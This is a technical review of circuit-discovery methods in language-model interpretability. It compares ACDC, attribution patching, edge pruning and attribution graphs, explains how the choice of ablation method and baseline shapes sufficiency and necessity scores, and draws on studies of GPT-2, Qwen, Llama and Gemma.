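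On IOI in GPT-2, this method removed half of the MLP blocks and 76% of the heads, while Edge Pruning removed none of the MLP blocks and 43% of the heads. Both circuits produced the right name about 95% of the time, but the smaller circuit's divergence from the full model was 0.47 and Edge Pruning's was 0.17. The smaller circuit looks better if the aim is only to get the answer right, but Edge Pruning's looks better if the aim is to reproduce the model's whole distribution of answers.

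### Cost and settings

The methods differ most in how their cost grows:

| Method | Computation needed | What the user sets |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | one forward pass per edge tested | threshold τ |
| EAP | two forward passes and one backward pass | number of edges to keep |
| EAP-IG | about *m* times as much as EAP | number of edges, and *m* |
| RelP | two forward passes and one backward pass | number of nodes or edges, and the propagation rules |
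| Learned masks | a full training run | target size or penalty on size |

Published accounts disagree on how much computation ACDC needs. Syed and colleagues describe it as exponential in the number of nodes, and Haider and colleagues as quadratic in the number of edges. The published algorithm tests each edge once, so the number of forward passes grows linearly with the number of edges, and roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

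Bhaskar and colleagues timed three of the methods on IOI, with each circuit keeping about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges:

| Method | Time, 200 examples | KL divergence | Time, 100,000 examples | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 0.92 | not run | – |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 3.47 | 3.4 hours | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 0.25 | 51 minutes | 0.20 |

EAP was by far the fastest method on the small set, but also by far the least faithful. Edge Pruning's time hardly changed with the size of the set because it ran for the same number of training steps each time. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced Edge Pruning and doesn't include EAP-IG or RelP, so it doesn't show how the better attribution methods would have done.

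None of these settings has a natural value. Researchers commonly try a range of sizes and take the smallest circuit that reaches a chosen faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues used 85%, and *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* adopted the same figure. In that study, the 85% circuit contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B but between 7% and 13% in the other three models. A different cut-off would have given different circuits, so the reported size depends on the cut-off as well as the model. At 85%, the circuit may also leave out components responsible for the rest of the behaviour.

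### What people still decide

The choices that come before a search can take a lot of work, as the animacy study shows. Its researchers needed prompts whose next word should name either a living or a non-living thing. They couldn't use an existing set of sentence pairs such as "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" and "Amanda was respected by some picture", because the two are identical up to the word the model has to predict, so patching between the prompts would change nothing.

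They wrote a template instead, which produced pairs such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a thing. They generated 20,000 pairs, used a language model to remove implausible ones, and then dropped those in which a key word took up more than one token in any of the four models, leaving 9,532 pairs. Since many endings are acceptable, the metric compares the average logit of several hundred nouns for people with that of several hundred nouns for things.

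Each model passed the test on only 45% to 50% of the remaining pairs, and the researchers searched for circuits using only the pairs on which it succeeded. This is standard practice and makes sense when the question is how a model does something, but the resulting circuits don't explain the pairs on which the model failed. Because the "living" nouns were all words for people, the results may not apply to animals.

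The values used to replace activations can determine whether a search works. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on two tiny transformers built to carry out known programs, so the correct circuit was known in advance. ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted inputs, but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. Such a failure is harder to detect in ordinary language models because the correct circuit is usually unknown.

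### Heads, neurons or learned features

The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks. This keeps the graph small, but each included MLP block contains thousands of neurons, most of which may have nothing to do with the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits at the level of heads and blocks with circuits at the level of neurons in five models. The models had 234 to 1,188 heads and blocks, and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

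For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to select the top 10% of nodes. They then took the nodes that appeared in at least half of these circuits and measured how much of a typical prompt's circuit they covered. The median was 88.6% for heads and blocks but 3.9% for neurons. Circuits of heads and blocks are therefore similar across prompts, while a circuit of neurons is mostly specific to one prompt. But the head-and-block circuits were also similar across tasks, so finer units may be necessary to identify what is specific to a task.

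A neuron may also respond to several unrelated things. To address this, researchers train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent a layer's activations using a few items from a large dictionary. These items are the features, and ideally each corresponds to one concept. Li and Subramani found preliminary evidence that circuits made of features do not solve the problem either.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that such dictionaries are less necessary than many researchers have assumed. In a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant function, though some responded to unrelated things. This is evidence that individual neurons can be understood. It is compatible with Li and Subramani's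 result, because a task could rely on easily understood neurons and still use different ones for each prompt.

### Attribution graphs and the replacement model

The tracing method that Anthropic published in 2025 uses features as nodes. The features come from transcoders, which are networks trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input through a small number of active features. Replacing the MLP blocks with transcoders gives a replacement model. The method then builds an attribution graph for a single prompt, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. To make the contributions add up, the method keeps the original model's attention patterns for that prompt and adds error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.

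An attribution graph therefore describes the replacement model, which can differ from the original. The transcoders learn to match the outputs of the MLP blocks, but they could compute those outputs differently. They also miss part of the output. Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) reported in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* that their features left 15% to 20% of the variation unexplained. Suppose an MLP block adds 5.0 to the score for "Mary" and the features account for 4.2. The error node supplies the other 0.8, so the total is right, but the graph doesn't explain that part. The attention patterns are also kept fixed, so the graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that word.

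For these reasons, researchers have to test the graph's predictions in the original model. They choose a feature that seems important, subtract its contribution from the original model's activations, and let the later layers recompute. They then check whether the output and the later features change as the graph predicts. For example, if the graph shows a "name already mentioned" feature lowering the score for "John", then suppressing that feature in the original model should raise John's score. If it doesn't, the connection may exist only in the replacement model. A successful test supports only the connections it covers, and only on that prompt.

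### Searching for sufficiency

Most automated searches select circuits for sufficiency. ACDC tests it after every deletion, and mask learning uses it as the training objective. Attribution instead scores each edge by the estimated harm from corrupting it while the others remain intact, but users then typically choose the circuit's size by its faithfulness. None of these procedures tests necessity by removing the whole circuit.

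A circuit can therefore score very well in the search and still be unnecessary, for example because the model has another route to the same answer. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a perfectly faithful circuit may misrepresent the full model's computation. Hanna and colleagues make a similar point about missing components. *Circuit Compositions* (2024), which trains masks to balance faithfulness against size, acknowledges that its method does not guarantee completeness. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) attributes part of the problem to searches that use only noising, which can overlook components that substitute for one another.

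The animacy researchers describe the circuits from their EAP-IG search as "only sufficient", so they ran the separate necessity test described earlier. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) also measures how badly the model performs without the circuit, but calls this completeness.

The separate test can give very different results. *S³martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2027) compared several searches in GPT-2 by ablating the circuits each one found, with heads and single neurons as nodes. The tasks were IOI and predicting the last letter of a three-letter acronym. Removing the circuits found by attribution, with or without integrated gradients, lowered accuracy by only 0.2% to 13%. Removing circuits of similar size chosen by actual patching lowered it by 55% on acronyms and 71% on IOI.

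The attribution circuits had only about 37 to 50 nodes, and larger ones might have done better. The benchmark also did not measure whether any of the circuits were sufficient. Zheng and colleagues were comparing these methods with their own, a learned mask. They trained the mask to reproduce the full model's output and give the right answer with nodes outside the circuit masked, not to make the model fail when the circuit was removed. Removing its circuit for the acronym task still lowered accuracy by 97.5%. A search for sufficiency can therefore find a circuit that is also necessary, but only the ablation showed that this circuit was necessary and that the attribution circuits were not.

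## Choosing how to switch a component off

Both circuit tests depend on ablation, which researchers carry out in many ways. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. They describe a method by six choices, shown here with the settings from the final test of the IOI circuit and from ACDC:

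| Choice | Options | IOI circuit | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, learned features | heads | heads and MLP blocks |
| What to alter | nodes, edges or whole paths | nodes | edges |
| Replacement value | zero, noise, a mean, or the output on another prompt | mean | output on the corrupted prompt |
| Token positions | all, or specific ones | specific | all |
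| Direction | remove clean information, or restore it | remove | remove |
| Set | the circuit or its complement | complement | complement |

Altering a path is more specific than altering a node or an edge, because it affects only one complete route from the input to the output. Path tests are the strictest but quickly become impractical. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can pass through one of 12 attention heads or skip them all, then pass through the MLP block or skip it. That makes 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion, paths across the model's 12 layers.

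### Direction and set

A researcher can remove clean information (noising) or restore it (denoising), and can do either to the circuit or to the complement, which gives four tests:

| Starting run | Change | Part altered | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | remove clean information | circuit | the behaviour disappears |
| Clean | remove clean information | complement | the behaviour remains |
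| Corrupted | restore clean information | circuit | the behaviour returns |
| Corrupted | restore clean information | complement | the behaviour stays absent |

Researchers usually test necessity by noising the circuit and sufficiency by noising everything outside it. Denoising the circuit is a less reliable test of sufficiency because, as Miller and colleagues point out, it lets clean information leak into the rest of the model. Suppose a proposed IOI circuit includes head 5.5 but wrongly omits head 8.6, which reads 5.5's output. If a researcher puts 5.5's clean output into a corrupted run, 8.6 can still pick up that output and pass it on. If the researcher instead starts with the clean prompt and corrupts every edge outside the circuit, clean information can travel only through the circuit.

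### What each replacement value deletes

A component's output on a prompt *x* is the sum of two parts:

$$a(x)=\mu+\delta(x)$$

Here *μ* is the component's average output over a set of reference prompts, and *δ*(*x*) is the difference from that average on this prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to compare zero and mean ablation. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only *δ*(*x*).

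In an invented example, one number in a head's output is 6.0 on the prompt about Mary and John. It averages 5.0 over prompts with three unrelated names and is 4.6 on one of those prompts.

| Method | Replacement | What it deletes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | everything |
| Noise | the output after adding random numbers to the embeddings | some of the information, depending on the amount of noise |
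| Mean | 5.0 | whatever sets this prompt apart from the reference prompts |
| Resampling | 4.6 | whatever differs between this prompt and the corrupted one |
| Optimal | a constant found by training | everything specific to this prompt |

Mean ablation and resampling keep whatever is constant across the reference prompts. All the IOI prompts end at a point where a name should follow, so the replacement outputs can still carry the information that a name comes next. A circuit tested with mean ablation therefore only has to choose between the names, while one tested with zero ablation must also include the components that lead the model to predict a name at all. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task, and also demonstrated this in a tiny compiled model.

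The reference set matters for the same reason. A mean over ordinary web text would not preserve the information that a name should come next, because most web text does not call for one. A description of mean ablation is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prompts used to compute the mean.

The choice of corrupted prompt has a similar effect on resampling. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives the example of replacing a name in an IOI prompt with a random one. This changes the task from simply producing the right name to choosing it over a random name.

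Resampling also adds information from the corrupted prompt. Miller and colleagues studied a circuit that helps Pythia-2.8B recall which of three sports an athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it chose the right sport about 33% of the time, which is chance level. Under resampling it scored 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, which pushed the model towards a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling but did far better under mean ablation. Its discoverers were only trying to find where the model recalls the fact, so the low score does not refute their finding.

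Zero ablation doesn't require a reference set, which can be hard to choose when prompts vary widely. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The study therefore used zero ablation, but treated a large drop in performance only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal. Such a drop could come from losing the constant part of the heads' output, even if the heads do nothing specific to the task.

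### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that ablating a component can harm a model in two ways. Deletion removes information that the model was using. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put it in a state that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion shows how important the component is.

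Suppose a head outputs 10 on 20% of prompts and 0 on the rest, and a later component switches on whenever it receives more than 1. The head's mean output is 2, so mean ablation switches the later component on every time, which is wrong for 80% of prompts. Replacing the head's output with 0 keeps the later component off every time, which is wrong for only 20%. No constant can do better, so deletion accounts for 20 percentage points of mean ablation's 80% error rate, and spoofing accounts for the other 60.

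Optimal ablation looks for the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[L\big(M_A(x,a),\,M(x)\big)\right]$$

*M*(*x*) is the full model's output, *M*_A(*x*, *a*) is its output with component *A* fixed at *a*, and the loss *L* measures the difference between the two. Li and Janson find *a*\* by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean. They also prove that no other replacement chosen independently of the prompt gives a lower average loss. Such a replacement is either a constant or a random draw from several constants, and the average loss of several constants cannot be lower than the loss of the best one.

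The proof does not cover patching from a matched corrupted prompt, since that prompt shares most of its words with the original and can still carry useful information about it. In practice, optimal ablation and matched-prompt patching gave similar results for single components. On IOI in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component did 89% as much harm as patching from the matched prompt, but only 33% as much as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling from a random IOI prompt, and 11% as much as zero ablation. Much of a component's apparent importance under the last three methods may therefore come from spoofing.

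The difference also affects whole circuits. The best 1,000-edge IOI circuit under optimal ablation diverged 32% less from the full model than the best under matched patching, and 88% less than the best under resampling. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand also compared better with automatically found circuits under optimal ablation. An automated search for circuits of the same size reduced the divergence by only 29%, whereas under the other methods it found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less divergence. Li and Janson argue that this favours optimal ablation, because a careful manual analysis probably captured the important components.

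That argument assumes that the hand-found circuit is close to correct, which the test is partly meant to establish. Training the constants can also make the circuit perform better than it would on its own. A constant carries no information about whether the answer is Mary or John, but it can raise the scores of names in general or offset a regular error in the circuit. The best constants also depend on which components are missing, so a search such as ACDC would have to retrain them for every candidate circuit.

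### Activations the model would not normally produce

A common argument for patching is that it uses realistic values. Mueller and colleagues note that a patched component takes a value it would produce on some input, whereas zeros and added noise may be unlike anything in normal use. But the combination of patched and unpatched values may be unnatural. Suppose a model's normal activations lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

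*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) uses this geometry to prove that patching individual coordinates will eventually produce unnatural activations for almost any shape of the region of normal activations. It also tests three common types of intervention and finds that all three move activations away from their natural distribution. Something similar can happen in a circuit test, where heads inside the circuit process one prompt while heads outside it supply values from another.

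Unnatural activations are harmless to many claims if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but they can mislead if they activate a route that the model does not otherwise use. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden units that separates class A from class B. Inputs from class A activate the first or second unit, and the third stays inactive on every natural input. To turn a B into an A, they took the average difference in activations between the two classes and added it to the activations of the B input. The network then answered A, but for one type of B it did so only through the third unit. Judging by the output alone, a researcher might have thought the intervention used the normal mechanism. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their usual range and repeating it in different contexts.

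A stricter test requires the circuit to work whichever of many natural values replaces each component outside it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) considered replacing every supposedly irrelevant node with any value it had taken on pretraining text. Early results showed that this test was much harder to pass than mean ablation, and the study used means instead. It acknowledges that means can produce unnatural states and remove variation the model needs, but argues that the loss of rigour is acceptable.

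The choice of replacement value probably matters more when a test ablates more of the model. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits by patching in values from corrupted prompts, then repeated some tests with mean values. Two docstring circuits, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, scored 0.00 under mean ablation, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. In that study, the circuits that still scored well when the method changed generally kept most of the graph.

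Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that results depended heavily on the ablation method when they ablated the components outside the circuit. Under resampling, their circuits for copying a sequence kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy in all but the smallest of five models, but under zero ablation, accuracy in the larger models fell almost to chance.

By contrast, Li and Subramani ablated the circuit itself, which is a much smaller part of the model. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation were correlated at 0.97. This suggests that the choice of replacement value matters more in tests of sufficiency, which ablate nearly the whole model when the circuit is sparse, than in tests of necessity.

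### How much the IOI score changes

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, but they got the 87% they reported for it by ablating nodes. This left in place connections that were not part of the circuit, such as direct links from the Previous Token Heads to the Name Mover Heads.

When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges instead, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Such a circuit also fails to match the model, and the test may have removed influences that normally make the right name less likely. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ignoring token positions also lowered the scores. With some combinations of these settings, the score fell below 0%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the wrong name.

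The score was also higher for sentences that begin "When John and Mary" than for those that begin "When Mary and John", where both repeat John later. It rose steadily with the number of prompts used to calculate the means, probably because a mean over a few prompts still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compared replacement values across several circuits. They scaled the scores so that 0 is the fully ablated model and 1 is the full model:

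| Circuit | Mean | Resampling | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, found by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| IOI, ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| Docstring, found by hand | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

The ranking of circuits depends on the ablation method. For IOI, the Edge Pruning circuit is the closest to the full model under resampling and the furthest from it under mean ablation. Resampling does not always give the lowest score, as the EAP-IG circuit for docstrings shows. Zhang and colleagues chose the sizes of the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits by their scores under resampling, which may have favoured these circuits in that column.

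#### Averages and individual prompts

Even with a fixed method, the IOI circuit's score varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of prompts could span up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores get this extreme when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit scores 20,000%.

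The order of the calculation therefore matters. Here are two invented prompts:

| | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Second prompt | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2 | 137.5% |

Dividing the average logit differences gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%, while averaging the two percentages gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the same circuit when they averaged the percentages.

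Dividing the averages gives more weight to prompts on which the full model has a strong preference, so tiny denominators affect the result less. But it also lets a shortfall on one prompt cancel an excess on another. In this example, 89% looks like a close match, although the circuit is 25% too low on one prompt and 100% too high on the other. Averaging the percentages weights the prompts equally, but a few extreme values can dominate the result. Showing the whole distribution of percentages avoids relying on either number.

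A circuit can also match the full model well on average but poorly on the prompts the model gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the hand-found IOI circuit chose the same name as the full model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on 15.2% of those the model got wrong. Under resampling, the figures were 91.2% and 40.6%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a circuit can explain how a model succeeds at a task without explaining most of its errors.

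### Matching the test to the claim

The claim being tested determines some of these choices. If a researcher says that a circuit consists of certain edges, the test should ablate all the other edges, including those between nodes in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues showed how much this can matter, using a core set of edges that ACDC had selected in every version of their copying task. With only those edges intact, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the five models. When they also kept every other outgoing edge from the same nodes, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. Accuracy rose by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest.

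Likewise, a claim about particular token positions needs a test at those positions. When Miller and colleagues tested the docstring circuit this way, its score fell, which suggests that important computation happens at positions the circuit leaves out. On the greater-than task, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) found position-specific circuits that were about as faithful as circuits without positions but had orders of magnitude fewer edges.

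In other cases, no single ablation method is right. Mean ablation hides the details of the prompt without steering the model towards any particular alternative. Resampling uses values the component actually produces, but may steer the model towards a wrong answer. Zero ablation suits a claim that the circuit can produce the behaviour without the rest of the model, though the circuit may fail only because zeroing puts the model in an unnatural state. Optimal ablation reduces spoofing, but it fits the replacement values for components outside the circuit to the task.

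A reader can judge the result only if the researcher reports all six choices, along with the metric, the order of averaging and the spread across prompts. For mean ablation, the report should include the reference prompts and their number. For resampling, it should explain how the researcher paired each prompt with a corrupted one. Mueller and colleagues fixed these pairs in their benchmark to test every method the same way.

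Repeating the test with several replacement values shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this for a method that ranks heads by how likely they are to be backup components in the IOI circuit. The method outperformed ranking heads by ablating them one at a time, whether the replacements were zeros, means, resampled values or random noise. It scored between 0.941 and 0.974, compared with 0.603 to 0.753 for one-at-a-time ablation, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a result does depend on the replacement value, the claim should specify that value. For example, a circuit may be "sufficient under mean ablation over prompts with three unrelated names" without being sufficient in general.

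## Measuring sufficiency and necessity

After choosing an ablation method, a researcher can put both tests on one scale. This takes four measurements of the same behaviour. They are the performance *F* of the full model *M*, of the circuit *C* with everything else ablated, of the model with only the circuit ablated (written *M* ∖ *C*), and of the fully ablated model (written 0). Sufficiency and necessity are then

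$$S=\frac{F(C)-F(0)}{F(M)-F(0)}\qquad\qquad N=\frac{F(M)-F(M\setminus C)}{F(M)-F(0)}$$

The denominator is the performance the model loses under complete ablation. *S* is the share of that performance that the circuit keeps on its own, and *N* is the share that the model loses without the circuit. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 0.1 for the fully ablated model, 3.1 for the circuit alone and 0.4 for the model without the circuit. Then *S* is 3.0 / 3.4, or 88%, and *N* is 3.1 / 3.4, or 91%.

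Wang and colleagues used a simpler version for the IOI circuit, taking *F*(0) as zero. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, at 3.10, so *S* is 3.10 / 3.56, or 87%. Zero is a reasonable baseline because the replacement values were averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which give no reason to prefer Mary or John. A small error in the baseline would not matter much, since an *F*(0) of 0.1 also gives 87%.

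### What a score of zero means

The baseline matters more when the ablated model favours the wrong answer, as it can under resampling. If *F*(0) were −3.5 and the other two measurements stayed the same, *S* for the IOI circuit would be 6.60 / 7.06, or 93%. The circuit would still fall short of the full model by 0.46, but the denominator would be twice as large.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* uses a scale of this kind. Its clean prompts call for a person and its corrupted prompts for a thing, so a score of zero means that the model prefers things as strongly as it does on the corrupted prompt. If the preference is +1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, a circuit with no preference scores 50%. On the IOI scale, a circuit scoring 50% would still favour the right name, by half the usual amount.

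Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, suggest using a small part of the model whose behaviour researchers already understand as the baseline to which a circuit is added. An empty model cannot show how one circuit builds on another. To find such a baseline, they looked for sets of weights that predict the next token from the current token alone. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings were enough to do this, with prediction errors that had a correlation of 0.959 with those of a simple table of word pairs.

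*S* and *N* also have to measure the same behaviour. Chang and Bergen describe their subnetworks as sufficient for predictions from the current token and necessary for next-token prediction in general, since ablating them greatly worsened the model's performance on ordinary text. The second behaviour is much broader than the first, so the two findings do not show that the subnetworks are both necessary and sufficient for the same behaviour.

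### Choosing the measure of performance

The logit difference suits tasks with one right answer and an obvious wrong one. It falls gradually as the model's preference weakens, so it shows damage even when the model's answer stays the same.

Accuracy is easier to understand and works when a task has many possible wrong answers, but it changes only when the model's choice changes. Suppose removing a circuit lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.2 on every prompt. The model still chooses the right name every time, so *N* is 0% by accuracy but 97% by logit difference if *F*(0) is 0.1. Accuracy can also make a circuit look closer to the model than it is. In the animacy study, the circuit for Qwen 3 4B restored 85% of the model's preference but scored 97% on accuracy.

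The difference in probability is another option. The animacy paper tried it but rejected it because the values fell within a narrow range, whereas the average logit difference was stable across the four models.

With KL divergence, lower is better and the full model scores zero, so *F* is the divergence *D* with its sign reversed, and the formulas become

$$S=1-\frac{D(C)}{D(0)}\qquad\qquad N=\frac{D(M\setminus C)}{D(0)}$$

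If the fully ablated model has a divergence of 2.0 and the circuit has a divergence of 0.2, *S* is 90%. This version of *S* cannot exceed 100%, because any departure from the full model's output lowers it. It is better for testing the claim that the circuit reproduces the model's output, including its mistakes and uncertainty.

The KL divergence is less suitable for measuring necessity, because a large divergence after ablation shows that the output changed but not that the behaviour disappeared. The model might still give "Mary" a higher probability than "John" while giving "the" or "a" a much higher probability than before. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the task measure for both tests and adding the KL divergence for sufficiency.

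### Scores above 100%

When *S* is measured with the logit difference, it can exceed 100%, often because the circuit omits components that normally reduce that difference. This happened when Miller and colleagues tested the IOI circuit by ablating edges. A score of 120% is as far from the full model as a score of 80%, and Wang and colleagues treated the two alike by defining faithfulness as the absolute difference |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|.

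*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) reports circuits whose faithfulness was far from 100%. Hanna and Mueller studied sentences that lead readers to expect the wrong structure, such as one beginning "After the politician signed the bill", where "the bill" may turn out to be the subject of the next clause. Their circuits for two kinds of sentence in Pythia-70M consisted of sparse autoencoder features. One circuit had 155 features and a faithfulness of 20%, and the other had 65 features and a faithfulness of 348%. They read both results as signs that important features were missing, and concluded only that the features they had found were influential. Getting close to 100% would have taken many hundreds of features.

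*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) shows how a circuit's score can cross 100% as the circuit grows. Gao and Gao gave Qwen3-4B a list of sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label, and had it label a new sentence. For example, sentences about bad experiences might have the label "bar" and those about pleasant ones "foo". They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label.

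To test sufficiency, they kept the heads they had identified and the late MLP blocks, and replaced the output of every other head with its output on a similar prompt. They did this only at the final position, where the model gives its answer. These are the approximate margins, worked out from the differences they report:

| | Labels such as "foo" and "bar" | Labels such as "zorp" and "quil" |
|---|---|---|
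| Full model | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| No heads kept | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 79 heads kept | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 heads kept | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Gao and Gao summarise the 79-head result as about 60% of the margin on both kinds of label. The figures in the table work out to 49% and 59% if *F*(0) is zero, and to 59% and 51% if *F*(0) is the margin with no heads kept. The choice of baseline therefore changes which kind of label the circuit does better on. With either baseline, the 79 heads kept far more of the margin than a random set of about the same size.

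Gao and Gao added 110 of the 189 heads after studying labels with meanings of their own, such as "animal" and "food". With all 189 heads, *S* is about 230% on both kinds of label. They conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. The result is good evidence that these heads are enough to produce the right label, but the circuit does not reproduce the model's behaviour. Its margin is more than twice the model's because it lacks other heads that reduce the margin.

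The test also covers only part of the computation, because the whole model ran as usual at every earlier position. Those positions include the labels, where the model stores the information that the final position reads. The researchers acknowledge this and rely on separate patching experiments to show how the model stores that information.

### Necessity of the whole and of its parts

A high *N* means that the model needs the circuit as a whole, but not necessarily every component in it. Adding fifty irrelevant heads to a necessary circuit would leave *N* about the same.

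Removing components one at a time seems the obvious way to find the irrelevant ones, but this fails when two components can do the same job. If either is enough, removing one changes nothing, and both look irrelevant. Wang and colleagues therefore tested each head after removing others. For a head *v*, they chose a set *K* of other heads in the circuit and calculated

$$\left|F\big(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\})\big)-F(C\setminus K)\right|$$

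This is the change from removing *v* once *K* has gone. A circuit is minimal if every head has some set *K* for which the change is large. (This formula comes from the caption of their results figure. The main text prints a different one, which compares removing *v* with removing *K* and does not match their explanation.)

In an invented example, the IOI circuit scores 3.10, and removing only the backup head 9.0 barely lowers the score, to 3.08. Without the three Name Mover Heads, the circuit scores 2.20, and removing 9.0 as well lowers the score to 1.70. With the Name Mover Heads as *K*, the minimality score of 9.0 is therefore 0.50, or 14% of the full model's 3.56.

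For most heads, Wang and colleagues used the head's own class as *K*, but for some they had to choose more carefully. Every head in the circuit changed the score by at least 1% of the full model's logit difference. This rules out heads with no effect, but the threshold is low, since 1% is a logit difference of only about 0.04. The freedom to choose *K* makes the test even easier to pass, because with 25 other heads in the circuit, there are about 34 million possible sets for each head. The test also takes place inside the isolated circuit, so a head can pass even if removing it from the full model, with all the other components running, would have little effect.

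#### Heads that matter only in groups

Gao and Gao applied a stricter test, removing single heads from the intact model, and found that no single head was necessary. Their circuit includes a group of "reader" heads, which find and copy the earlier labels that go with the new sentence's category. Removing any one of these lowered the margin by at most 0.09, but removing twenty together lowered it by 0.74, slightly more than the model's full margin of 0.68 on prompts with twelve examples. Without those twenty heads the model slightly favours the wrong label, so their *N* is a little above 100% if *F*(0) is zero.

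No single head is necessary because each contributes only a small part of the margin. No head directly adds more than 0.2, so at least seven heads must contribute to a margin of 1.3. A search for one indispensable head would fail even if the researchers had identified the mechanism correctly. Gao and Gao did not run Wang and colleagues' version of the test, in which a head can count as necessary after others have been removed.

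*N* can also be negative. Another group of 24 heads works against the most recent label in the prompt, and removing them raised the margin by 1.39, almost tripling it. These heads help determine the model's answer, since without them it is biased towards whichever label came last. A test that kept only components with a positive *N* would discard them.

#### A few edges that matter a great deal

The animacy study found the opposite pattern: ablating only the 20 edges with the highest attribution scores was enough to remove the behaviour, although the circuits that reached 85% faithfulness were far larger. Since the full model scores 1 on the study's scale and the corrupted run scores 0, *N* is 1 minus the faithfulness that remains:

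| Model | Edges in the sufficient circuit | *S* | Faithfulness without the top 20 edges | *N* of the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 86% | 0.014 | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 92% | 0.031 | 96.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 88% | 0.056 | 94.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 86% | 0.015 | 98.5% |

Accuracy fell to between 2% and 11%, well below chance. The ablated edges carried information from the corrupted prompt, which served as the baseline, so the models answered as if they had read that prompt rather than becoming undecided.

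Removing other groups of 20 edges did much less damage. The researchers tested the edges ranked 21 to 40, 41 to 60 and so on up to 200, as well as 100 random selections from the same range, and at least 58% of the preference remained every time. The top 20 are therefore unusually important, even among highly ranked edges.

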